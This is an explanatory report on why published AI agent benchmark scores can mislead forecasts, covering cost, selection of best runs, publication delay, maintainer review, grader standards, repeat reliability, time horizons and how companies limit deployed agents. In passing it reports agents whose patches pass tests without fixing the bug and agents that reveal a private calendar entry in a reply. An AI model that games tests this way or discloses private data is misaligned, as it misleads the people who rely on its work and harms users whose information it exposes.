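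For years, comparisons of agents also left out the cost of running them. Kapoor and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that if cost was ignored, researchers would build extremely expensive agents just to top leaderboards. One way to raise a score by spending more is to let an agent try again. If an agent has a 40% chance of success on each attempt and can tell when it has succeeded, allowing up to five attempts raises its chance to 92%, at an average of 2.3 times the cost. A reader who saw only the two success rates might think the higher one came from a better model.

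Kapoor and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against cost. The agents worth considering are those that no other agent beats on both measures, known as the Pareto frontier. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) computed this frontier automatically for nine benchmarks in web browsing, programming, science and customer service. Many research groups can afford these evaluations, since 242 agent runs cost about $46,000 in total according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*.

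ARC Prize now publishes a dollar figure next to each score. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing it. A forecaster who wants to know whether agents will replace people at some task needs both costs. Higher scores do not always cost more, though. GPT-6 Astra's best result in the Provider Adapter cost less than any of its results in the standard harness.

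### How old the models in papers are

Delay has the opposite effect to selection. Iacono examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and found that the newest model in each had a median age of 281 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so these medians are not estimates for the whole field. Even a recent preprint can use old models. Three of the preprints went online on 15 July 2026 with models that were between 455 and 722 days old.

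If time horizons double at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate how far such a paper lags behind:

understatement = 2^(age of the model / doubling time)

If the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every four months, which is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, a paper published nine months after its model's release understates the current maximum by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If the paper's agent could handle two-hour tasks, the best agent at publication could handle tasks of about nine and a half hours. This assumes that the paper's model was the best available at its release.

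| Age of the newest model | Understatement if horizons double every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 395 days | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |

In medicine the delay has been growing. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed and could date the newest model in 5,775 of them. The average age of these models rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

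The median randomised trial used a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the choice of model contributed more to this gap than the time trials take. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials used models about as recent as those in other studies, although this group included only 22 trials.

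A growing delay between a model's release and the publication of its results makes progress look slower, in addition to making current abilities look weaker. On average, the age of the newest model rose by about four months each year, so its release date moved forward by only about eight months per year. Someone who plotted medical results by publication date could therefore measure only about two thirds of the real rate of progress.

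A model's age is an imperfect measure of its capability because a company may release a strong model and a weak one on the same day. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured capability instead, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used a language model to extract details, mostly from abstracts, of 18,574 papers on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and education. For the 12,668 papers they could score, they compared the best model each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scores 7.9 points higher, so at that pace 10.45 points correspond to roughly a year.

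The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Most papers do not state when they tested the model, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that those tests took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave medians between 3.83 and 14.84 points. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the gap was only 3.52 points, perhaps because researchers who report dates are also more careful about which model they use. These figures measure the gap on the day of the test, so they do not include the further delay before publication.

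Readers can easily miss the gap, because 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general instead of about the model tested. Someone who reads "language models fail at this task" can't tell from that sentence that the researchers tested a model from two years earlier.

Most of this evidence comes from research on applications. Forecasters who extend benchmark trends more often use leaderboards and company announcements, which can appear on the day a model comes out. They can also plot each score by the model's release date instead of the paper's publication date, so that late papers do not distort the trend. Recent points are still scarce, however. If the newest data are nine months old, a forecast for one year ahead extrapolates over 21 months.

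### Models that outsiders never test

Even a chart with no publication delay covers only released models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the distance to the best public model, so the distance to the best existing model may be larger. Arena lists only models that the public can use and sends the results of unreleased models privately to their makers.

Companies often have a finished model for some time before they release it. If, for example, a company's staff can use a model four months before the public can, and horizons double every four months, the staff have an agent with twice the horizon of the best public one. Outsiders rarely learn the actual delay, and it can change when a company decides to test a model for longer or keep it for its own research.

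Some models are never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of safety concerns. How such missing scores affect the public record depends on why they are missing. If companies held back only their failures, the record would still include the best models. But a model withheld for safety reasons may be its company's most capable, in which case the record understates what existing models can do. The variants that Meta tested and dropped are missing because they lost a contest for human votes, and one of them could have been the best at agent tasks.

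Unreleased models hardly matter to a forecast of what companies can buy until somebody sells them, and even a released model may be deliberately limited. But unreleased models may be the only ones that matter to a forecast of AI research inside a laboratory. Someone making that forecast can correct the best public result for selection, then treat it as a minimum and add a wider margin above it than below.

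### When the two errors cancel

Selection and delay can cancel out. In the SWE-bench Verified example, the top score rose by one point a month in the most recent six months. At that rate, an excess of 3.1 points from picking the best of ten is worth about three months of progress, so a paper that came out three months late would be almost exactly right about the current frontier. Here is the same calculation for three kinds of source, with an equal excess for each and the delays that Iacono found:

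| Source | Error from selection | Error from delay | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement on release day | +3.1 points | 0 | +3.1 points |
| Preprint after 56 days | +3.1 points | −1.8 points | +1.3 points |
| Journal article after 395 days | +3.1 points | −13.0 points | −9.9 points |

The sources differ by 13 points, even though the average of their three totals is less than two points below zero. A forecaster who draws a line from last year's journal articles to this month's announcements will therefore find progress that never happened. The totals also depend on the speed of progress. At 2.65 points a month, the average rate since August 2024, the preprint would be 1.8 points too low instead of 1.3 points too high.

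The equal excess is also a simplification. A company with a model to sell has more reason to pick its best harness and benchmarks than a hospital that runs a trial, so the source with the shortest delay may well have the largest selection error. Errors that cancel in one year can also stop cancelling in the next. If selection stays the same while delays grow, as they did in medicine, published scores will be too high at first and too low later, and the trend through them will be too flat throughout.

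A forecaster therefore has to correct the two errors separately, which requires knowing the number of runs, the harness, the exact model version and the test date. Papers often leave these out. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse.

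## Passing a test and doing acceptable work

Even if a forecaster has corrected a published score for faulty tasks, cheating, selection and delay, and knows how often the best current agent passes a test, a forecast about useful work still depends on whether passing work is acceptable to the person who needed it. That person may reject a patch that passes every test. The job may also include steps that the test leaves out, and an agent that succeeds once may fail at the same task the next day.

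### Passing patches that maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR checked this premise on SWE-bench Verified by having maintainers, the people who decide whether a project accepts a patch, review patches written by agents. The four maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a code testing tool). They reviewed 296 agent patches covering 95 of the 500 tasks, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written each one. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest). In the main comparison, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

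Maintainers sometimes reject good work over matters of taste. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

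Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or did not fix the reported bug even though they passed the tests. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the agents' scores still fell by about half, so maintainers' objections to minor details can't explain the whole gap.

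The reasons for rejection also show how a score can rise without much benefit to users. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the automated score rose clearly, because the newer model passed the tests with poor code on many tasks where the older one had failed them. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

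METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise it, whereas human contributors usually get feedback and try again. METR thinks better prompts and more elicitation could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later models may write cleaner code. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which maintainers normally expect in a patch.

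METR's results hardly changed when it corrected for its assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The assumption seems harsh, given the faulty tests that OpenAI found, but in a small check of such patches, METR found valid ones for only one of 27 tasks. The choice of projects matters more. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, so the average gap for the other nine projects could be quite different.

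If the gap between the automated score and acceptance stays constant, it affects the level of a forecast but not its trend. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. METR found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score.

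Even a constant gap is hard to apply to newer models. Subtracting 24 points from February 2026's top score of 80.9% gives an acceptance rate of 57%, while assuming that maintainers reject half of the passing patches gives about 40%. METR's data don't show which estimate is closer, because none of the five models passed the tests that often.

The gap is also large when measured in time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, and about eight minutes if it meant that maintainers would accept the work. If horizons double every four months, the shorter one would take between ten and eleven months to reach 50 minutes. Both estimates are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths.

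### Graders that are stricter than users

A grader can also reject work that many users would accept. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks for personal assistants, such as checking a bill or planning a trip. The tasks were built from patterns in more than ten million real requests. On 90 of them, a model grades each attempt against a list of criteria, typically seven or eight. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

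In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant that every guest at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. One saved listing is out of date, and two branches of another restaurant share a name. The agent must also name the files that settled the budget and the timing. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%) but passed only 152 (29%). Another 331 failed only because the agent did not name the right files. The request did ask for the files, so the grader applied the rules correctly, but a user who only wanted a place to eat would have been happy with nearly all 531 attempts.

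A correct answer can also come with a harmful action. Koc and colleagues found that 9.9% of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, but the agent fails if it mentions that entry in its reply. A benchmark that checked only the appointment would pass such an attempt. An agent can also fail some safety criteria by leaving something out of its answer, so not every safety failure is a harmful action.

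Human graders can also apply the wrong standard. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. The Decoder suspects that attractive layouts influenced the experts. If so, better formatting alone could raise a model's score.

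### Jobs and steps that benchmarks leave out

A grader that applies exactly the user's standard can still judge only the tasks in the benchmark. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of work appear in 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the US government's catalogue of 1,016 occupations. On 90 examples, the model's matches agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

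The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields that people do largely on computers were almost absent:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

These low shares mean there is little evidence on whether agents are good or bad at management or law. The shares also should not match employment exactly, since much employment is physical work that no software agent could do. Programming ability may carry over to other fields, because people in many jobs use software.

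Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that benchmark makers choose fields largely for convenience, favouring work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. This could bias forecasts upwards, because companies can train models most easily on tasks that a program can check, so agents may be improving fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. A forecaster who applies the trend in coding scores to legal work would then expect too much of agents.

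Benchmarks also leave out parts of the work within a field, such as finding the relevant information. In GDPval, the prompt contains every detail the model needs, according to Under30CEO's account of a critique by the research firm SemiAnalysis. An employee would often have to search emails, spreadsheets and old documents first. Suppose an agent can do 80% of tasks when it has all the information, and it finds the information 70% of the time. If the two are independent, it will complete 56% of the tasks in the office.

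Benchmarks also commonly leave out unclear instructions, with good reason, because nobody can fairly grade an answer to a request with several reasonable meanings. But even clear instructions can cause trouble when reworded. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models five rewordings of each task with the same meaning. Many models did worse on the rewordings, although most coped well when the researchers made their tools fail. A benchmark with only one wording per task can't reveal this sensitivity to wording.

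### Whole projects and eight-hour tasks

Some newer benchmarks cover much more of the job. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 complete projects, most of them past work by freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural designs, video, computer games and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

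A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that experts rated the best model's work as equal to or better than a professional's on about half of GDPval's 220 public tasks. Both benchmarks contain real professional work, and both results were probably sound. But GDPval tasks supply all the context, while the Remote Labor Index uses entire projects and leans towards design and multimedia, where agents had less practice. Someone who read only the GDPval paper would have thought agents were much closer to replacing professionals than someone who read only the Remote Labor Index paper.

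By June 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 2.5% to 4.17%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) describes this as hardly any movement. Out of 240 projects, the rise is from six to ten. Such small counts could easily differ by chance, so they establish neither a rate of progress nor a standstill. The description also understates the rise when it is measured in log-odds, where it equals a rise from 50% to 63%.

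Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher who worked on the index, told *Human Resources Director* that she did not expect a rapid jump. She may be right, but scores near zero are weak evidence for her prediction, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. The June figure also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but agreement this high can occur by chance when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time. The agents clearly failed at the great majority of the projects, but different evaluators might have accepted a few more or fewer.

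The index excludes projects that require talking to a client, so the agent never has to ask what an unclear brief means. Mazeika and colleagues also left out back-end programming because evaluators could not easily check it on their web platform. Agents are relatively good at programming, so the index may underestimate the share of all remote work they could do.

GDPx, the benchmark that Kan and colleagues published with SemiAnalysis in November 2026, puts more weight on finding information. According to Under30CEO, the agent in its finance task joins a mock private equity deal in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company, and must search about 2,000 files for the facts it needs. The default time limit is eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.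 Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

Claude Opus 5.5's 12% is an average score across eleven fields, not the share of tasks it completed. According to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, GDPx weights the fields equally but grades some as pass or fail and others on a continuous scale. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in law and finance, so its average in the other nine was about 14.7%. Safety filters also lowered some scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. The lower scores suit a forecast about products, because a blocked task is a failure for the customer, but they understate what the model itself can do.

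Scores on hard benchmarks are also low partly because their makers look for tasks that current agents fail. ShellBench's makers ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on each candidate task to help judge whether it was difficult and fair enough to include. Tamindir notes that GDPx's tasks come from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies, and these startups benefit if the models appear to have much left to learn. The tasks may be realistic, but they aren't a random sample of the work of lawyers or chip designers, so a forecaster can't conclude from GDPx that agents can do 12% of expert work.

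Here are the four benchmarks of everyday and professional work side by side:

| Benchmark | Typical task | Condition for success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (September 2025) | One piece of work, with all the context in the prompt | Experts prefer it to a professional's work or rate it as equal | About 50% |
| Remote Labor Index (June 2026) | A freelance project with a median length of 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept it | 4.17% |
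| GDPx (November 2026) | An assignment in a simulated workplace, with a limit of eight hours | Differs by field | 12% |
| ShellBench (November 2026) | A personal request, with a median of 188 files | The attempt meets every criterion | 62.5% |

The scores differ by a factor of 15 and are not consistently higher or lower on newer benchmarks. A statement such as "agents can do half of professional tasks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks were tested and what standard was used to judge the work.

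### Once, at least once or every time

The ShellBench score of 62.5% belongs to GPT-6 Astra and is the average over single attempts. Koc and colleagues had each model try every task three times under each set of conditions, which yields two further measures. Let p be an agent's chance of success on a particular task. The three measures are then averages over all tasks:

success in one attempt = average of p

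success in at least one of three = average of 1 − (1 − p)³

success in all three = average of p³

Papers usually write success rates as pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. The third is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all three of three attempts.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5% in one attempt, 75.1% in at least one of three and 48.8% in all three. If it had an independent 62.5% chance on every task, the last two figures would be about 95% and 24%. These three scores are enough to work out how often it succeeded zero, one, two or three times:

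| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Independent attempts with a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

On almost three quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded all three times or failed all three times. Its chance of success must therefore vary greatly from task to task, with many tasks it can nearly always do, many it can hardly ever do, and fewer in between.

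This makes retries much less useful than one would expect from the average. Based on the shares in the table, an agent that has failed once succeeds on its second attempt only about 23% of the time, instead of 62.5%. After two failures, it succeeds on the third attempt about 13% of the time. A forecaster who assumed that attempts were independent would expect two retries to add about 32 percentage points to GPT-6 Astra's success rate, but they add less than 13. A retry also requires someone to notice that the first attempt failed. A programmer can run tests, but a user who asked for a restaurant may not find out until they arrive.

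The same pattern means that an agent that has succeeded at a task once is more likely to succeed at it again. After one success, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both of the other attempts about 78% of the time, compared with the 39% expected if attempts were independent. A company will therefore learn more about how well an agent does its regular tasks by testing the agent on them than by relying on the average score.

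Part of the inconsistency comes from the grader. Koc and colleagues had ShellBench's grading model judge the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. Such errors make some runs of three successes look like two, and some runs of three failures look like one success. GPT-6 Astra's actual results may therefore be even more consistent than the table shows.

Developers can also work on repeat success directly. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes a method that lets an agent retain what it learns from its mistakes. On 161 tasks, the method raised the share completed in at least one of three attempts from 73.9% to 80.7%, and the share completed in all three from 51.6% to 64.6%. The second measure rose by almost twice as many points, so someone who followed only the first would have missed about half of the improvement.

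Forecasters have few such figures to extrapolate, because many researchers run each task only once. For instance, *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) tested agents on five benchmarks, with three attempts per task on one and a single attempt on the other four. A single run per task is enough to estimate the average success rate, but it can't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time.

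### From a 50% to an 80% time horizon

Time horizons raise a similar problem, because few people would give important work to an agent that fails half the time. METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, made before it enlarged its set of tasks, were 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

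In 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple rule that would convert one horizon into the other. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of getting through the task then shrinks like the amount of a radioactive material, which halves at regular intervals:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

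Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The chance of success is 80% when t is h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 × h. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gives an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes.

METR's two horizons also determine its S-shaped curve for the model, so the predictions can be compared at other lengths:

| Length of task | Ord's model | METR's fitted curve |
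|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, as the ShellBench results suggest for everyday requests. Suppose that an agent can do half of the tasks at every length with no risk of failure, and that Ord's model is right for the other half. The agent's average success would then fall steeply at first but never drop below 50%. An average over many kinds of tasks can therefore be much flatter than the curve for a single kind.

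The comparison involves a single model, and METR's curve is fitted rather than directly observed. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 would have moved the 80% horizon too far from the 50% horizon, and so would a few failures on easy tasks. But the correction lowered 50% horizons by at most 20%, and it would have to almost triple the 80% horizon to bring Claude Opus 4.5 into line with Ord's model. His idea may still apply within one kind of task, but it was much too optimistic in this case as a rule for converting METR's published horizons.

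If both horizons double every four months, a model with an 80% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would arrive almost 14 months after Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who read "agents can do five-hour tasks" and planned on 80% reliability would expect that reliability more than a year too early.

Performance at higher success rates is even harder to forecast. For 99% success, Ord's model gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve gives about seven seconds. If even a few tasks in the set are faulty, neither estimate is very reliable.

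### Reliability over two years

Rabanser and colleagues looked for a trend in reliability itself. Their 15 models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each one attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from another, τ-bench, five times. The second set is small because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks. To measure whether the outcome was the same each time, they calculated

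outcome consistency = average of (2s − 1)²

where s is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task counts as 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

They combined this with measures of whether the agent takes similar steps each time, copes with changes in the task, and can predict when it is likely to fail, to give an overall reliability score. Over 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on GAIA. But recent models were better at estimating their own chance of success and broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks.

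Repeat success may have improved more than these results suggest. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Its consistency is a perfect 1, but its repeat success is only 50%. A second agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Its consistency is only about 0.8, but it succeeds on all three attempts at 82.5% of the tasks. Almost any user would prefer the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, which makes sense for studying how agents behave but makes the measures of little use for judging how much work agents get done.

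The study also covers only two benchmarks, each with one harness, and it ends before GPT-6 Astra. It is reasonable evidence that reliability does not automatically improve as fast as accuracy, but it is too little to forecast how reliable agents will be in two years.

How much reliability matters depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable if it acts alone. For a forecast about agents whose work a person reviews, the natural measures are success in one attempt and the time the review takes. Success in at least one of several attempts is relevant only where someone can easily pick out the good result. For an agent that handles the same request every week without supervision, success on repeated attempts is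 closer to what its owner needs, and even three successes in a row are a low standard for a task that comes up 50 times a year.

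## From research prototype to deployed product

An agent that does acceptable work in a researcher's tests still has to reach the people who need that work done. People who make forecasts about products usually assume that this takes little time, and that buyers get the same model, harness and computing budget used to get the published score. New models tend to reach products quickly, but companies often run them in a narrower harness and let them do less without asking permission. Sometimes companies don't release them at all.

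### Demonstrations, prototypes and products

News about "an agent that can do X" may refer to any of four things. A staged demonstration, usually a video, shows a system working on an example its makers picked. A research prototype is a system that its makers run under conditions they choose, to show that something can be done. In a limited release, the makers let selected outsiders try the system. A deployed product is a system that people outside the team use for their own work, at their own cost and risk.

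| | Who picks the tasks | Who finds out about failures | Who pays for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | The makers, often after trying several | The makers | The makers |
| Research prototype | The makers, usually before the run | The makers, and readers if the paper reports them | The makers |
| Limited release | Selected users, within limits the makers set | Those users and the makers | Both |
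| Deployed product | Anyone who has access | Users, and sometimes their customers | Users, and sometimes their customers |

A demonstration shows only that the system succeeded once. If an agent has a 15% chance of success on each task, a company that tries ten tasks has about an 80% chance of at least one success to film. A benchmark result is better evidence because failures lower the score, but the researchers still chose tasks they could set up and grade.

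Surveys of companies blur the same distinctions. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) lists published figures for the share of organisations with agents in production, ranging from LangChain's 57.3% to Capgemini's 2% "at scale". The surveys asked different people and used different thresholds. LangChain sells software for building agents, so many of its respondents probably build them. A forecast that half of companies will use agents could be right or badly wrong, depending on what counts as use.

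### Devin, from video to product

Devin, a programming agent from the start-up Cognition, has been through all four stages. In March 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented it as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". A Cognition video appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from the freelance platform Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown checked the claim and, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, did the job himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and failed.

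Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published that month, put Devin's score at 13.86%. That was far above earlier systems, but Devin still failed about six out of seven tasks. Only selected users had access at first. Devin became generally available in December 2024 at $500 a month, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, then tested the product on 20 tasks from their own work at the research company Answer.AI. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. It succeeded at the first two, so a team that had stopped there would have reported a perfect record. It later failed at similar tasks, and the testers found no pattern that would have let them predict which ones would work. When they asked Devin to put several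 applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that doesn't support this, it spent over a day trying.

Three successes out of 20 is 15%, almost exactly the benchmark score from ten months earlier. The match is partly luck, because the 95% interval for so few tasks runs from about 3% to 38%, the tasks differed in kind from the benchmark's, and Cognition had probably improved Devin in the meantime. Still, a buyer could have got a fair idea of what to expect from the published score, but not from the video.

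Devin then improved considerably. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. These percentages are not comparable with the 15%, because customers learn which tasks suit Devin, and a task that never leads to a pull request may not count. Cognition says Devin is good at clear, checkable tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It does worse when requirements are vague or change halfway through, and people still have to review work that tests can't verify.

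Sales grew later still. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $492 million in May 2026. The figure passed $1 billion in September and $1.4 billion by December, when Cognition also said that Citi had deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers. These are the company's own figures, and Exame's *Startup de IA que escreve código dobra receita em 4 meses* (2026) notes that Cognition had not explained how it calculates annualised revenue. Some of the revenue may also come from Windsurf, a code editor that Cognition owns. Still, the near tripling of revenue between May and December is hard to explain unless many customers find the product worth paying for.

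A forecaster who believed the 2024 Devin video would have correctly expected Devin to be on sale soon, but would have misjudged what buyers would get. Someone who concluded from the Answer.AI test that such agents had no future would have been wrong within a year or two. Cognition took nine months to put Devin on general sale, and almost another year before it could report that customers merged two thirds of Devin's pull requests.

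### How much freedom companies give agents

Devin's customers give it whole tasks, but most deployed agents in the best available survey had much less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover 86 systems in production or in a pilot.

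Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% reported that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people check the agent's output. The paper's summary describes these teams as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could name several methods, and 52% also used a model as a grader. Because so few people answered, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 56% to 80% for the ten-step limit and 59% to 90% for human evaluation.

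Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed limit their agents by fixing the order of the work in advance. An agent that prepares insurance requests, for instance, looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and can't decide to do something else. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and only inside a sealed test environment.

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from AI companies, and ten named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the best available at the time. The premise that research soon reaches users therefore held for the models but not for how they were run. The teams adopted the latest models within months but gave them short, fixed routines.

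Pan and colleagues found that agents took more steps on average when the survey results included prototypes and research systems. They read this as evidence that teams reduce agents' autonomy before deploying them, but it could also mean that the most autonomous prototypes never get deployed. The survey can't separate these explanations because it did not follow individual systems over time.

Several groups are missing from the sample. Pan and colleagues found their respondents largely through professional networks and events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams work in the Americas. The main results leave out systems that companies had retired, so they show what surviving systems have in common but not what distinguishes them from failures. Only 111 of the 306 respondents stated what stage their system had reached. Some companies, possibly including those with the most advanced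 agents, don't let their staff give interviews. The survey was for people who build agents, so it reveals little about general coding agents, which a few companies build and many programmers use.

Solozobov cites newer data from Anthropic on its coding agent Claude Code, where a "turn" is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's reply. In late 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early 2026 that threshold had risen above 45 minutes. These figures cover only the longest turns in one product, but they suggest that the ten-step limit was already a poor description of coding agents. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for other fields, so the 68% is best read as a figure for late 2025.

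Whether the limits will loosen depends on why companies set them. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, think the limits reflect real weaknesses in the models. They tested models on 150 customer support tasks in a simulated online shop, and even the best one in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40%. In one case, GPT-5 had to find tickets that belonged under "returns" and missed a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived. Surge AI, the company behind the study, sells such simulated environments for training models, so it has the same interest in low scores as the startups behind GDPx. The tests also don't show that failures become more common after ten steps.

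If runs are short because models are weak, better models should lengthen them considerably. If each step carries a 1% risk of a serious error, a company that wants at least 90% of runs to be free of such errors can let its agent take ten steps before somebody checks. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the agent can take 105. Real risks vary from step to step, but the example shows how a company could reasonably set the limit at ten steps one year and a hundred the next.

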